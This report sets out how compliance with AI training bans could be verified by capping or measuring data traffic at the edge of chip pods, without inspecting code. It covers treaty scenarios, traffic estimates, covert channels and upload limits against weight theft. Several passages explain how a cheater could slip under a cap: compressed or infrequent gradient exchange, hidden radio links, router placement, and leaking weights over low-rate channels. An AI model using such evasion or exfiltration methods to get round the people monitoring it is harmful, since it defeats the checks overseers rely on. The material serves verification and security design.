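# Verifying AI facilities by bounds on bandwidth and leakage, without access to their code

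## AI facilities, the rules to be checked and the parties involved

Verification means giving one party good reason to believe that another is following agreed rules. In AI policy, the rules would mostly concern data centres, where companies and governments train and run AI models on specialised chips. Many proposals for checking such rules involve inspecting the code, the data, or records of what the chips computed. A smaller group of proposals requires no such inspection. Their designers limit or measure what crosses the boundary of a facility, or of a group of chips inside it, and argue that a forbidden activity could not be carried out within the limit. Such a limit is called a bound, meaning a stated maximum, such as bytes sent per second, that holds whatever software the chips run.

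Suppose that two rival states sign an agreement that lets both keep serving their existing AI models but bars them from training larger ones. Policy researchers have studied similar agreements for some years. Scher and Thiergart (2024) suggest reading their survey, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, as an answer to how the United States and China could check each other's compliance with a bilateral deal. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would have a coalition led by the same two countries restrict the scale of training while keeping current applications available. In each case, a state that stops while its rival secretly keeps training gives that rival an advantage, so neither will stop just because the other promises to.

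The prover runs a facility and wants to show that it follows the rules. The verifier wants assurance of this and does not trust the prover. In the two-state agreement, each government is the prover for its own data centres and the verifier for the other side's. The same roles fit a company and its regulator. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) uses the terms for an AI developer that owns the machines and an auditor who sets the threshold and supplies the monitoring tools. The difficulty of the problem depends a good deal on who the prover is. Scher and Thiergart assume a cheater with the resources of a state. Sarbakysh and Moskvin accept much weaker security because they have in mind a confidence-building measure within one country.

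### Chips, links and the two kinds of work

Almost all the arithmetic in a modern AI model is matrix multiplication, and an accelerator is a chip built to do many of these calculations at once. Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) are the leading accelerators. Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips do the same job, and the AI company Anthropic runs its Claude models on more than a million Trainium chips, according to Peake's *AI Chip Architectures*. A server, or node, holds a few accelerators, racks hold the servers, and a big site connects many racks into one cluster. The largest clusters no longer fit on one site. Google, Cisco and Marvell are turning to networks that connect data centres in different regions, according to Shilov's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters past single data centers* (November 2026).

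Links get slower as they get longer. Inside a server built around Nvidia's A100, a chip from 2020, the GPUs can exchange about 600 gigabytes a second. The ordinary Ethernet cable that Sarbakysh and Moskvin had between their two test servers carries at most about 12.5 gigabytes a second. Production clusters use faster cables, but their links between servers are still slower than the links inside them, and a bandwidth bound deliberately widens that gap. Here, a pod is a group of chips with fast links inside it and a restricted link to everything else.

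These links carry weights, tokens, gradients and checkpoints. A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model behaves. The model DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion weights, which at two bytes each make a file of about 1.3 terabytes. Tokens are the short pieces of text, each a word or part of one, that a language model takes in and produces. Each token takes up a couple of bytes. A gradient has one number for every weight, showing which way to adjust that weight so that the model does slightly better on the text it has just processed. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved partway through training, from which the operator can resume after a fault.

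Training a new model at or beyond the size and ability of the best existing ones (frontier training, from here on) takes far more chips than one copy of the model needs. The usual answer is to run many copies side by side. Each copy takes its own share of the text, makes a forward pass over it to produce predictions, then a backward pass to work out a gradient. With K copies, gradients g₁ to g_K and a step size η, the simplest update is:

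new weights = old weights − η × (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_K) / K

Real training recipes add refinements, but the average is what matters for verification. No copy can compute it alone, so at every step each copy sends out data about as large as the model itself and receives the same amount. If the copies skip this exchange, they drift apart, and the operator ends up with K different models, each trained on only a fraction of the text.

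Inference, the running of a finished model to answer requests, has no such step. Requests and answers are both sent as tokens, and each answer depends only on the weights and the request, so two copies serving different customers never need to exchange anything. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that traffic between copies differs by several orders of magnitude between training and inference. Every bandwidth cap, an enforced limit on how much data may cross a given boundary per unit of time, relies on that gap.

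Within a single copy of a model, though, training and inference look much more alike. A large model does not fit on one chip, so it is split across dozens of accelerators, sometimes a hundred or more, which constantly exchange intermediate results during both training and inference. A verifier who slowed every link in the building would therefore stop the permitted work along with the forbidden work. Instead, the limit has to apply to traffic into and out of a group of chips just large enough to hold one copy, called a pod.

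All this describes how people train models at present, especially pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model improves by having its own attempts scored, consists largely of inference. Sarbakysh and Moskvin list reinforcement learning among the cases where a cap may not work, but did not test it.

### What a verifier may want to check

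The two-state agreement has one main prohibition, but a verifier could want assurance on several quite different matters. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats most of them as the same problem of establishing which models, data and code a facility used and then running whatever tests the rule calls for. This is natural for a verifier who expects access to the content of the work, if only through confidential tools. For a verifier who can observe only the facility's boundary, the rules pose separate problems.

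Bounds are best suited to checking a ban on frontier training. Treaty drafters tend to write this ban as a ceiling on the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run, as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* does. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, distinguishes two ways of checking compliance. Under inference-only verification, the monitored chips may only run inference on permitted models. Training verification allows some training, and the verifier checks that it stays below the ceiling, which Lui thinks is arguably the harder technical task. A bandwidth cap fits the inference-only approach, but it meets only part of Lui's definition because it can't show whether the models are permitted.

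A separate rule is that only approved models may be in use. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* includes this rule among its design goals. A bandwidth cap is nearly useless for checking it, because a harmless answer and a dangerous one may have the same number of bytes. Sarbakysh and Moskvin concede that their limit distinguishes training from inference but not inference on one model from inference on another.

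Other rules concern testing. Baker and colleagues give the example of a requirement that developers measure how far a new model would help someone obtain weapons of mass destruction, and deal with any unmanageable risk before they release it widely. To check compliance, a verifier has to know that the test took place, that it was a good test, and that the model tested is the one in service. Measuring the amount of traffic can't establish any of these, and Scher and Thiergart count the third among the main difficulties.

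Finally, the agreement may require that model weights stay where they are. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model on other chips, out of the verifier's sight, and can train it further. Scher and Thiergart see promise in using strong security to keep weights inside one data centre and monitoring that data centre closely. Bounds on bandwidth and leakage suit this rule well because the weight file is enormous and the answers sent to customers are small.

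Verifying any of these rules also requires checking for undeclared compute, the chips that the verifier does not know about or does not monitor. Even a perfect cap on every declared pod does not limit those chips. Baker and colleagues split verification into checking the uses of AI chips that a prover declares and checking that there are no other uses, whether in known data centres or in hidden ones.

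There is some disagreement over how useful a coarse check is, even on declared chips. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* reasonably argues that what the parties can verify will shape which rules they negotiate. It predicts that totals such as the operations spent on training, or the share of computing that goes to training rather than inference, will not be enough to guard against covert development. A similar objection could be made to a bandwidth cap, but a cap does more than report a ratio because, if it holds, it makes one kind of work very slow.

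### Where the idea came from

Bounds have two separate origins, one in arms control for chips and the other in computer security.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin credit the arms-control version to a 2024 report by Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at the research organisation RAND. Kulp's term was the "Fixed Set", meaning a small set of tightly networked chips that an owner cannot easily network with any more. Scher and Thiergart took up the idea later that year and worked out what limits it would need. Their example is a group of 128 chips with fast connections to each other but very little bandwidth to the outside, "enough for inference tokens but not training gradients". They singled this out as an especially promising way to classify what chips are doing. They thought it would need physical access, monitoring and only minor changes to existing technology, but no access to code.

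The security version also dates from 2024, when the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt proposed limiting uploads to defend against the theft of weights. The reasoning is similar to that in the treaty case. Stealing a file of more than a terabyte over a low-bandwidth outward link takes a long time, so somebody may notice. Anthropic has since built limits on outgoing bandwidth into ASL-3, one of its graded sets of security measures.

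The two versions require very different limits. Sarbakysh and Moskvin found that a limit of one megabyte per second between servers was enough, on their small test cluster, to keep a training run from finishing in reasonable time. With the same limit on a facility's outward link, DeepSeek-R1's weights could still leave in a little over two weeks. Making the theft take twenty years would require a limit of about two kilobytes per second, far less than a busy pod needs to send its answers. A verifier who cares about stolen weights therefore has a reason to use a leakage bound rather than a limit on total traffic. A leakage bound limits the information that can leave without being explained by declared, permitted work.

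### The position in December 2026

In their review of earlier work, Sarbakysh and Moskvin name no treaty or law that limits bandwidth or leakage, and the only limit in use that they mention is Anthropic's own. Otherwise, there are only prototypes and a growing number of proposals.

The prototypes are small. Sarbakysh and Moskvin ran theirs in 2026 on four GPUs in two servers, with monitoring software that the prover would control, and they call this version trivially spoofable. They report that Amodo, another group in the field, has built a limiter into networking hardware, and that Amodo and a group called Ulyssean have each prototyped network taps, devices that copy or measure the traffic on a cable without interrupting it. Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* proposes a more restricted pod, which would get only the machines it needs to serve models up to a fixed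 maximum size, with tight limits on fast memory and storage as well as on the outward link. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses different physical evidence and tests whether the electric current that a GPU draws can show that it is doing its declared work. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) records a meeting in May of over 100 researchers and engineers on how outsiders can get trustworthy evidence about AI systems without free access to weights or infrastructure.

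None of this is ready for a treaty. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, argues that a pause on training agreed today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites, and that verification tools would allow the data centres to be switched on again. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), from Oxford, concludes that states could verify rules on data-centre AI within a few years, given serious effort.

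The most detailed policy proposal that would use such tools is Plan A, published in July 2026 in *AI 2040* by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for its earlier scenario *AI 2027*. Plan A is mainly a recommendation, written as a story in which the United States and China strike a deal in 2029 and humanity holds off building superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, until 2040. *Introducing Plan A*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes how the deal would work. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips, trace an estimated 98.5% of the existing ones, and move them all into licensed data centres that the other side may audit. Preparing the monitoring equipment would take one to two years. The plan uses bounds as a security measure, limiting bandwidth so tightly that getting a model's weights out over the network would take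 decades.

The order of steps matters for the two-state case. In *a short summary of ai 2040 plan a*, countries first declare their computing infrastructure and then pause all new training runs, probably through inference-only verification. This is nearly the same as the agreement to keep serving models and train no larger ones. The day after the launch, *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, the project's list of open problems, said that the capacity to retrofit data centres for inference-only use was partly in progress and needed more work.

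Other proposals are more modest. IFP, a think tank in Washington, wants the US government to use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. The AI Futures Project itself proposed a smaller first step in November 2026. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) asks AI companies to report regularly how they divide their computing between research, safety work and customers. Outside auditors would check the figures, but the proposal sets no bounds.

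Plan A promises an agreement that works without trust. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* objects that the parties would still have to trust the initial declarations of compute, the monitoring hardware, the inspectors, the rules for classifying work, and each other not to use inspections for spying. The list is fair, and a bandwidth cap shortens it only partly. A device that only counts bytes reveals little to a spy and needs no elaborate rules for classifying what each program is for. But the parties would still need assurance that the device works as claimed and that every chip is behind one.

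## Why a bound appeals to a verifier who cannot see the code

A count of bytes does not, on its own, show that a facility isn't training a frontier model. The verifier has to argue from one to the other, and the argument takes the same form for every kind of bound:

1. The forbidden workload needs at least X of some resource, such as bytes per second across the edge of a pod.
2. The monitored links can supply at most Y, whatever software the facility runs.
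3. The facility has no other way of getting the resource.
4. Y is far smaller than X.
5. So the workload cannot run at all, or it runs about X/Y times slower.

Step 1 is a premise about algorithms. X is the least that any method known to the verifier needs, and somebody may find a method that needs less. Step 2 is a physical premise. A switch that can pass at most a million bits a second has that limit whatever program is running, even one nobody has written yet. Step 3 assumes that nothing escapes the measurement, and one unlisted cable is enough to make it false. A verifier can check the capacity of a switch with instruments. It is harder to show that there is no algorithm that needs less than X and no unmeasured route out, because a failed search for either proves little.

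Suppose that training at full speed would exchange X bytes a second and the link carries only Y. Training then takes 1 + X/Y times as long if the chips must wait for each exchange to finish, or X/Y times as long if they can compute during the exchange. These differ by at most 1% once X/Y reaches 100, so the report can use X/Y as the slowdown factor, which is how many times more time or chips the forbidden workload needs under the bound.

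Scher and Thiergart worked through the example of Llama 3.1, Meta's 405-billion-weight model, on pods of 128 Nvidia H100 chips. In ordinary training, each pod would send out about 810 gigabytes of gradients every 6.2 seconds, so X is about 131 gigabytes a second. Serving text from the same pod takes roughly 85 kilobytes a second. They suggested a cap of 125 kilobytes (one megabit) a second, which would slow ordinary training by a factor of about a million. Rather than rely on that figure, they assumed that a cheater could cut the traffic 10,000-fold by exchanging updates less often and compressing them. This lowers X to 13.1 megabytes a second and the slowdown to a factor of about 105, a reduction that comes entirely from step 1 rather than from the hardware.

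A bound makes a workload strictly impossible only if it limits a total, such as the number of bytes that may ever leave a building. If it limits only the rate, a cheater can still finish the workload slowly. Sarbakysh and Moskvin concede this but do not think it matters much if the slowdown is around 100-fold, since a three-month training run would then take 25 years. Waiting is more practical for someone stealing weights, who needs only one transfer, than for someone training a model, who is delayed at every exchange. Preventing weight theft therefore requires a much tighter limit than preventing training.

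### Why provers keep their code closed

The obvious alternative is to let inspectors read the code, which needs little new technology. Provers have several reasons to refuse.

An inspector who can read everything on the chips can copy the model's weights. The inspector may also be able to remember the main idea behind know-how in the code, such as the model's design and the method for training it. Between rival states this could defeat the purpose of the agreement, because each side would be teaching the other to train better models. The facility's memory also holds what its users typed, including medical questions, legal drafts and company plans that the operator may have promised to keep private.

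Military and intelligence work may also run on the same chips. In some of the futures where states would need verification, Scher and Thiergart expect AI code to be among a government's most sensitive information, comparable to the location of its nuclear weapons. They suggest keeping AI data centres away from sensitive military sites, partly so that inspectors can enter a data centre without learning about those sites.

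Even if the prover lets inspectors read its code, the chips may run different code once the inspectors have left, and Scher and Thiergart doubt that inspectors could easily be confident that this won't happen. Genuine code can also be hard to judge. Training and inference use the same basic arithmetic, and a state with good programmers can disguise a training program as something else. Rice's theorem, a result in the theory of computation, rules out any procedure that correctly decides, for every possible program, whether it has a given behaviour. Inspectors could require simple code in an approved style, but this would restrict how the prover builds its systems.

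A verifier could instead try to recognise training from outside, by signs such as the power that the chips draw. Scher and Thiergart expect a well-funded cheater to get past many such tests, for example by making training 20% slower so that it resembles inference. Disguising the run doesn't defeat a bandwidth cap, because the pods still have to exchange updates over a link that is too slow.

A bound also spares the verifier from accounting for everything the chips did. If an operator instead tried to prove innocence by listing every job, it could hide forbidden work in the gap between the operations a training run needs in theory and those it uses. Chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, so a run that needs 10²⁵ operations in theory may use 1.5 × 10²⁵. With a capped pod, the verifier has no such list to reconcile, because if the cap holds, the pod cannot contribute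 efficiently to a larger training run, whatever else it does.

### What a bound offers, and where each advantage stops

The device only counts bytes, so the traffic can stay encrypted. Sarbakysh and Moskvin think that traffic volumes might reveal a little about the models in use, but no personal data or company secrets. However, the verifier has to treat every permitted byte as potentially hostile, so Y is the full capacity of the link, including the part that legitimate traffic uses. Encryption also causes a problem when the operator needs to load a new model. Loading Llama 3.1 at one megabit a second would take about 75 days, so Scher and Thiergart propose opening the link to full speed every 48 hours or so, and the verifier will then want to know what went through. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest, among other options, passing incoming weights through a server that the verifier trusts, which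 would check them first. This might well work, but the prover would have to put its most valuable file on a machine it has reason to distrust.

The prover can also rewrite its inference code or switch to another model without asking anyone, as long as its traffic stays under the limit. But a cheater can use the same freedom to look for training methods with a smaller X. Sarbakysh and Moskvin mention LoRA, which trains only a small fraction of a model's weights and so needs to exchange much less data. Scher and Thiergart count bandwidth limits among the mechanisms that depend on how AI is built today and could become useless if methods change, whereas an inspector with access to the code could adapt.

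The device the verifier has to trust can be very simple. In Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, Greenblatt suggests splitting the signal in the outgoing fibre-optic cable so that several independent monitors count the same traffic. Some of them could be made by a different process, in case one supplier has hidden a backdoor, and they could stay off the internet, with only a display for staff to read. Simplicity also helps politically, since a minister can understand a limit on data speed. The rest of the building is less simple to check, because somebody has to inspect the cables, watch them on camera and make sure that a cable sold as slow is not secretly fast. Even a simple counter gives the verifier little assurance if it runs as software on the prover's own machines, as it did in Sarbakysh and Moskvin's prototype.

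The limit is a number, which diplomats know how to negotiate. In Sarbakysh and Moskvin's protocol, the verifier proposes a default of one to ten megabits a second between servers, and a prover who can show an unusual need may ask for more. Many provers would have honest reasons, because a cap set for text may be too tight for images or video. But each doubling of the limit halves the slowdown, and a verifier who has agreed not to look at the code has little to check the request against. If the parties later decide that a large training run is safe, they can raise the limit by changing the networking equipment. A government that wants to abandon the deal can do the same, and Scher and Thiergart compare this risk to the American withdrawal from the Iran nuclear agreement.

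The last advantage is that a small breach does limited harm, because a bound weakens in proportion to the leak. Some other security methods fail all at once. For example, if an attacker extracts the secret key that a chip uses to sign reports of its location, those reports become worthless. In the Llama example, with a cap of 125 kilobytes a second and a slowdown of 105, a hidden link that carried a tenth as much again would reduce the slowdown to about 95, which hardly changes the verifier's conclusion. But a hidden radio as fast as a 5G phone, which Scher and Thiergart put at about 500 megabits a second, would eliminate the slowdown.

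### Large secrets and small ones

The harm a leak does also depends on the size of what the prover or verifier wants to keep inside. A model with a trillion parameters (weights), stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, or eight trillion bits. Leaking the whole file at one kilobit a second would take eight billion seconds, or about 250 years.

| What leaves | Size | At 1 kilobit a second | At 1 megabit a second |
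|---|---|---|---|
| The trillion-parameter model | 1 TB | about 250 years | about 3 months |
| The same model compressed 16 times | 62.5 GB | about 16 years | about 6 days |
| A description of an algorithm | 10 KB | 80 seconds | less than a tenth of a second |

The published compression factor of 16 probably overstates the danger here. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, achieved it on a small model whose weights took up two bytes each. If the weights took up one byte each to begin with, the same method would compress them by a factor of about seven, and the wait would be about 36 years.

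Compression matters much less than the gap between the first two rows and the third. Ten kilobytes is a few pages of text, enough to explain a new training method to an expert, and any practical limit on a working link will let it out before long. The same goes for a password or one patient's medical record. So a bound can keep a model's weights in a building, but not the idea that made the model good. A bound helps a prover protect algorithmic secrets only by removing the verifier's reason to read the code. Leaks also add up, so a thousand leaks of one kilobit a second carry as much as one leak of one megabit a second.

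Computer security had to deal with small leaks long before AI. In 1985 the US Department of Defense adopted its *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, better known as the Orange Book, as a standard for judging computers that hold information at several levels of secrecy. Part of it deals with covert channels, which let a program send information through something not meant for communication.

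*A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (Gligor, 1993) describes a covert channel that exists in many operating systems because they number new processes (running programs) in sequence. A spy program with access to secrets either starts a process or does nothing. Its accomplice, which has no such access, starts two processes and compares their numbers. Consecutive numbers mean the spy sent a 0, and a gap means it sent a 1. In most systems this channel can carry between 10 and 500 bits a second. Assigning the numbers at random reduces that to almost nothing, with little overhead.

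Other channels are so deeply built into a computer that removing them would badly slow it down, so the Orange Book allowed some to remain. It required developers to state the capacity of any known channel whose use their audit records could not detect, and its chapter *A Guideline on Covert Channels* gave evaluators rates for judging those capacities. More than 100 bits a second counted as high, because many computer terminals of the time ran at about that speed. Less than one bit a second was acceptable in most settings. Where possible, the system was supposed to be able to record the use of any channel that could carry more than one bit every ten seconds.

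Gligor was not satisfied with these thresholds, which had no specific policy behind them, and argued that the right limit depends on the secret. For a collection of 10,000 classified satellite images, he judged a channel of 10,000 bits a second tolerable, though that is a hundred times the Orange Book's "high" rate. It would leak about 18 images an hour, less than 0.2% of the collection, and auditors would probably notice a channel in use for that long. For a 64-bit encryption key that stays in use for eight hours, he recommended a limit of about 0.002 bits a second, because a channel of only 0.1 bits a second would leak the whole key in under 11 minutes.

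The Orange Book precedent supports tolerating a leak after measuring it and judging it against the size of the secret, but it offers less support for doing so without seeing the code. Orange Book evaluators could ask the developer for source code and complete design documents, and analysts found many covert channels by studying them. A verifier outside an AI facility has to establish the completeness premise without these materials.

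### Upload limits for model weights

In its strongest form, Greenblatt's 2024 proposal, published by Redwood Research, would cap the total data that a model's servers may ever send out. If the cap is smaller than the weights, even an attacker with full control of the servers cannot send the whole model out over the network.

For an upload limit to work, a model has to produce fewer bytes of answers in its lifetime than it has bytes of weights. Greenblatt argued that the two quantities might be fairly close for a developer's best model. Under the scaling rules of the time, such a model would train on about 20 tokens per parameter, and a developer who expected to generate vastly more tokens than that in service would do better to spend the money on a stronger model. Compression could narrow the remaining gap. The developer would keep copies of a weaker model, whose theft would not matter much,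 on both sides of the limit. Since both copies make the same guesses about the next token, the servers need to send only enough information to correct the wrong ones. Greenblatt hoped this might reduce the traffic to 0.1 bits per token. He gave upload limits about a 25% chance of cheaply forcing a thief to break into the building, and about a 60% chance of at least being a useful line of defence.

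The first part of this argument is somewhat weaker for busy servers. By Sarbakysh and Moskvin's rough figures, a pod of 72 GPUs may need to send about 1.4 megabytes of tokens a second, which comes to a terabyte in about eight days. If the tokens were compressed to 0.1 bits each, the same pod would take about three and a half years to send a terabyte. A large company runs many pods, so a strict limit on the lifetime total looks hard to meet for a popular model, even with excellent compression. A limit on the rate is still useful because it gives the defender time to notice a theft.

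Anthropic's limits are of this less ambitious kind. In May 2025, the company introduced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls", which limit the traffic leaving a secure environment, as part of the ASL-3 protections for its model Claude Opus 4. Anthropic explained that an attempt to move the weights should show up as unusual traffic, which security systems can then block. The announcement gave no figure for the limit, but Anthropic expected to reach rates low enough that even an attacker who had already broken into much of its network would find it very difficult to steal the weights before being detected.

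Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes its bandwidth limits as experimental, whereas most of its other controls follow established practice at security-conscious organisations. It also says the limits forced the company to find out how data was leaving its internal systems. The completeness premise requires this knowledge, which evidently took work to get even for the people who had built the systems. Anthropic designed the ASL-3 protections against criminals, corporate spies and similar attackers, and left nation-state attackers and sophisticated insiders out of scope. A treaty verifier would have to assume that its opponent is a state that owns the building. Anthropic also sets and measures the limits itself to protect its own property, so it does not need to convince a distrustful outsider that the measurements can be trusted.

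## Capping the traffic between groups of chips

To cap a facility's traffic, the verifier first has to decide which cables to slow down. AMD's *AI Networking Built for Scale* (2026) describes an AI data centre's network as three layers. The scale-up network connects a set of chips so that they work as, in effect, one computer, usually inside a single rack. The scale-out network connects the racks to each other, and the front-end network connects them to users, storage and everything else. A pod's boundary has to enclose the scale-up network, so the cap applies to the other two layers.

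In ordinary training, the scale-out network carries the gradients. SemiAnalysis' *Chip Specifications* lists its speed as 400 gigabits a second for each Nvidia H100. Text inference hardly needs this network, so the crudest measure is to unplug it. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* suggests replacing the cables between racks with copper ones that run at about 100 megabytes a second, and rates this as achievable with a year's preparation. The front-end network, which connects each server to users, data and storage, also needs a limiter, because a cheater could send gradients over it. Nvidia describes new systems in which this connection runs at several terabits a second.

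Once the pods are laid out, the parties agree on a traffic limit, and a device at the edge of each pod counts the bytes that cross. If the count exceeds the limit, the device can raise an alarm or throttle the link. An alarm is easier to add, but it leaves a fast link in place and requires someone to respond. A throttle holds back the excess traffic automatically. Either could work against frontier training, which takes months and so gives the verifier many chances to notice a violation.

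Lucid Computing uses a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips as an example of a pod just big enough for the largest permitted model. The rack has 13.5 terabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the fastest kind, and about 17 terabytes of slower memory. Running a model with six trillion weights at one byte each would take up six terabytes of the fastest memory and leave about seven for work in progress. Lucid estimates that training needs at least eight bytes per weight, so the same pod could train a model of about 1.7 trillion weights in its high-bandwidth memory alone, or about 3.8 trillion if it also used the slower memory. No cap on traffic would prevent this, because nothing would have to cross the pod's edge. The main obstacle is the small number of chips. Lucid's reference frontier run would take one pod about 110 years, even if the model fitted in its memory. Smaller runs would take less time, and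 Lucid does not claim that its design stops them.

### The gap between training and inference

Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate how much traffic a cap has to tell apart, using DeepSeek-R1 as their example. With two bytes for each number in the gradient and a step every ten seconds, ordinary training produces this much traffic in each direction:

671 billion × 2 bytes ≈ 1.34 terabytes per step

1.34 terabytes ÷ 10 seconds ≈ 1.3 × 10¹¹ bytes a second

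For inference, they take a node of 72 chips, each of which handles 10,000 tokens a second at two bytes per token:

72 × 10,000 × 2 bytes ≈ 1.4 × 10⁶ bytes a second

Training therefore needs nearly 100,000 times as much bandwidth as inference. Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge that the estimate is rough. The step time is its least certain number, and a step of one minute would cut the training figure to a sixth. Many inference nodes would also send less than estimated, because 10,000 tokens a second is near the top of what current hardware achieves with this model. Errors of this size hardly matter when the gap is so wide. A training method that needs far fewer exchanges, such as DiLoCo, is a more serious threat to a bandwidth cap.

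### Choosing the limit

The highest proposed limit is over a thousand times the lowest, perhaps because the gap leaves so much room. The proposals differ mainly in what their designers expect a legitimate pod to do.

The lowest is 100 kilobytes a second per rack, from *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, which derives it from Google's total traffic. In late 2025 Google had computing power equal to roughly three million H100 chips, or 30,000 racks of 100 chips each, and it was processing 480 trillion tokens a month. The post puts the load at 12 billion tokens per rack every second, which is a slip. There are about 2.6 million seconds in a month, so the correct figure is:

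480 × 10¹² tokens ÷ (2.6 × 10⁶ seconds × 30,000 racks) ≈ 6,000 tokens a second per rack

At three or four bytes of text per token, this comes to about 20 kilobytes a second. The post gives the same figure in bytes, so the slip does not affect its proposed limit. A bigger weakness is that 6,000 is an average over every chip Google had. Many of those chips were presumably training models or idle, so a rack busy serving customers must have handled a good deal more.

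Lucid Computing starts instead from a rack running at full capacity. When its example pod does nothing but read prompts, it can perform 3.6 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. Each token takes 8 × 10¹¹ operations, so the pod reads up to 450,000 tokens a second, about 70 times the Google average. As plain text this is 1.8 megabytes a second, or five to six with a generous allowance for encryption and formatting. Prompts full of images take 50 to 150 bytes per token and could bring the incoming traffic to 30–60 megabytes a second. Lucid left room for twice that and set the cap at one gigabit (125 megabytes) a second in each direction, averaged over a minute. It used an AI research tool to produce these calculations, and nobody has yet built the design.

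Two other limits fall in between. Sarbakysh and Moskvin chose one megabyte a second between servers after looking at the traffic on their test cluster. A limit of 10 megabytes a second per rack has come up in discussion of Plan A, based on a rough estimate from ChatGPT that a busy rack exchanges a few megabytes of compressed text a second.

The table below shows how each limit would affect ordinary training of DeepSeek-R1 if a full copy of the model sat behind one capped link. Without a cap, the copy would exchange gradients every ten seconds.

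| Limit per second | Where it applies | Share per chip | Time for one gradient exchange | Slowdown factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 kilobytes | Rack of about 100 chips | 8 kilobits | 5 months | 1.3 million |
| 1 megabyte | Server with 2 chips | 4 megabits | 16 days | 130,000 |
| 10 megabytes | Rack of 72 to 100 chips | About 1 megabit | 37 hours | 13,000 |
| 125 megabytes | Pod of 72 chips | 14 megabits | 3 hours | 1,100 |

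The limit of one megabyte a second covers only two chips, so it allows more traffic per chip than the limit of ten. A figure from a small test can't simply be applied to a large pod. At full load, the 72-chip node in Sarbakysh and Moskvin's estimate would need 1.4 megabytes a second, which exceeds their own limit and is 14 times the lowest limit in the table. An operator under the lowest limit would have to spread its customers over many more racks or leave chips idle.

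Any of these limits would make ordinary training far too slow to be practical, but the choice of limit matters if a cheater reduces traffic. If a cheater training DeepSeek-R1 could achieve the 10,000-fold reduction that Scher and Thiergart allowed for, training would still take about 130 times as long under the lowest limit, but only 13 times as long at one megabyte a second, and a limit of 125 megabytes a second would not slow it at all. Lucid recommends deriving the cap from a model of the expected workload rather than from normal data-centre network speeds.

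Judging by Lucid's own figures, a tighter cap on outgoing traffic would hinder training more, with little effect on most inference. Nearly all the heavy traffic in Lucid's estimate goes into the pod. Text answers need only one or two megabytes a second of outgoing bandwidth, and the heaviest outgoing load Lucid considers needs about ten. In ordinary training, a pod has to send as much as it receives. An outgoing cap of 20 megabytes a second would therefore slow the exchange of gradients about six times more than Lucid's cap does, while prompts with images could still come in at the full rate. The tighter cap would probably be too low for pods that generate images.

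Lucid also relies on a second obstacle, a router that assigns each incoming request to a random pod in a group of at least 100. Pods could receive data only through this router, so they could not address each other directly. The router is meant to hinder the use of models too large for one pod. Suppose a cheater wants to train a model with 60 trillion weights, ten times the size of the one the pods are built to serve. One copy would fill the high-bandwidth memory of at least 36 pods. Each pod would hold one part of the model and would have to pass its results to a pod holding the next part, but only about one pod in 36 would have that part. The cheater would have to send each message 36 times on average, or 16 times if each pod also used its slower memory to hold a larger part.

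Even without the router, exchanging gradients for this model would keep each pod's link busy for about 26,700 seconds per step, compared with nine seconds of computing, a slowdown by a factor of about 2,900. The router adds little if the model fits in a single pod, because every copy then needs the same averaged gradient, so it hardly matters which pod a message reaches.

The router also fails if the operator decides which pods sit behind it. A cheater could put all the pods that hold one part of the model behind the same router, so that any pod chosen at random would hold the part the cheater needs. To prevent this, Lucid proposes periodically reassigning pods to routers at random, under an auditor's control. After each reshuffle, a cheater would need 30 to 70 hours per pod to move the parts of the model back into place.

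### The two-server experiment

The only published measurements so far of a cap during both training and inference come from a very small cluster. Sarbakysh and Moskvin rented two servers on Microsoft's Azure cloud, each with two A100 chips. The chips inside a server exchanged data at about 32 gigabytes a second, roughly a twentieth of the speed possible in a well-equipped training cluster. On each server, a small monitoring program read the network counters and sent the readings to a database, where a second program checked them against the alarm thresholds.

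For the forbidden work, they trained two language models further on C4, a large collection of web text. One was the eight-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1, trained for 400 steps. The other was a 3.7-billion-weight version of Mixtral, a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token. They split each model over all four chips, so both weights and gradients had to cross the cable between the servers at every step.

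The permitted work was answering written questions with Llama 2 70B on a single server, generating pictures from short captions with Stable Diffusion XL, and generating five-second video clips with Wan2.2.

Both training runs averaged two to three gigabytes a second between the servers. Text inference averaged about 10 kilobytes a second, at least 200,000 times less. Image generation came closest to the proposed limit of one megabyte a second, peaking at about 700 kilobytes a second. This was under a light load of one image every two seconds, and doubling that rate would presumably have exceeded the limit. Video generation stayed further below the limit because each clip took so long to compute that the chips sent nothing most of the time.

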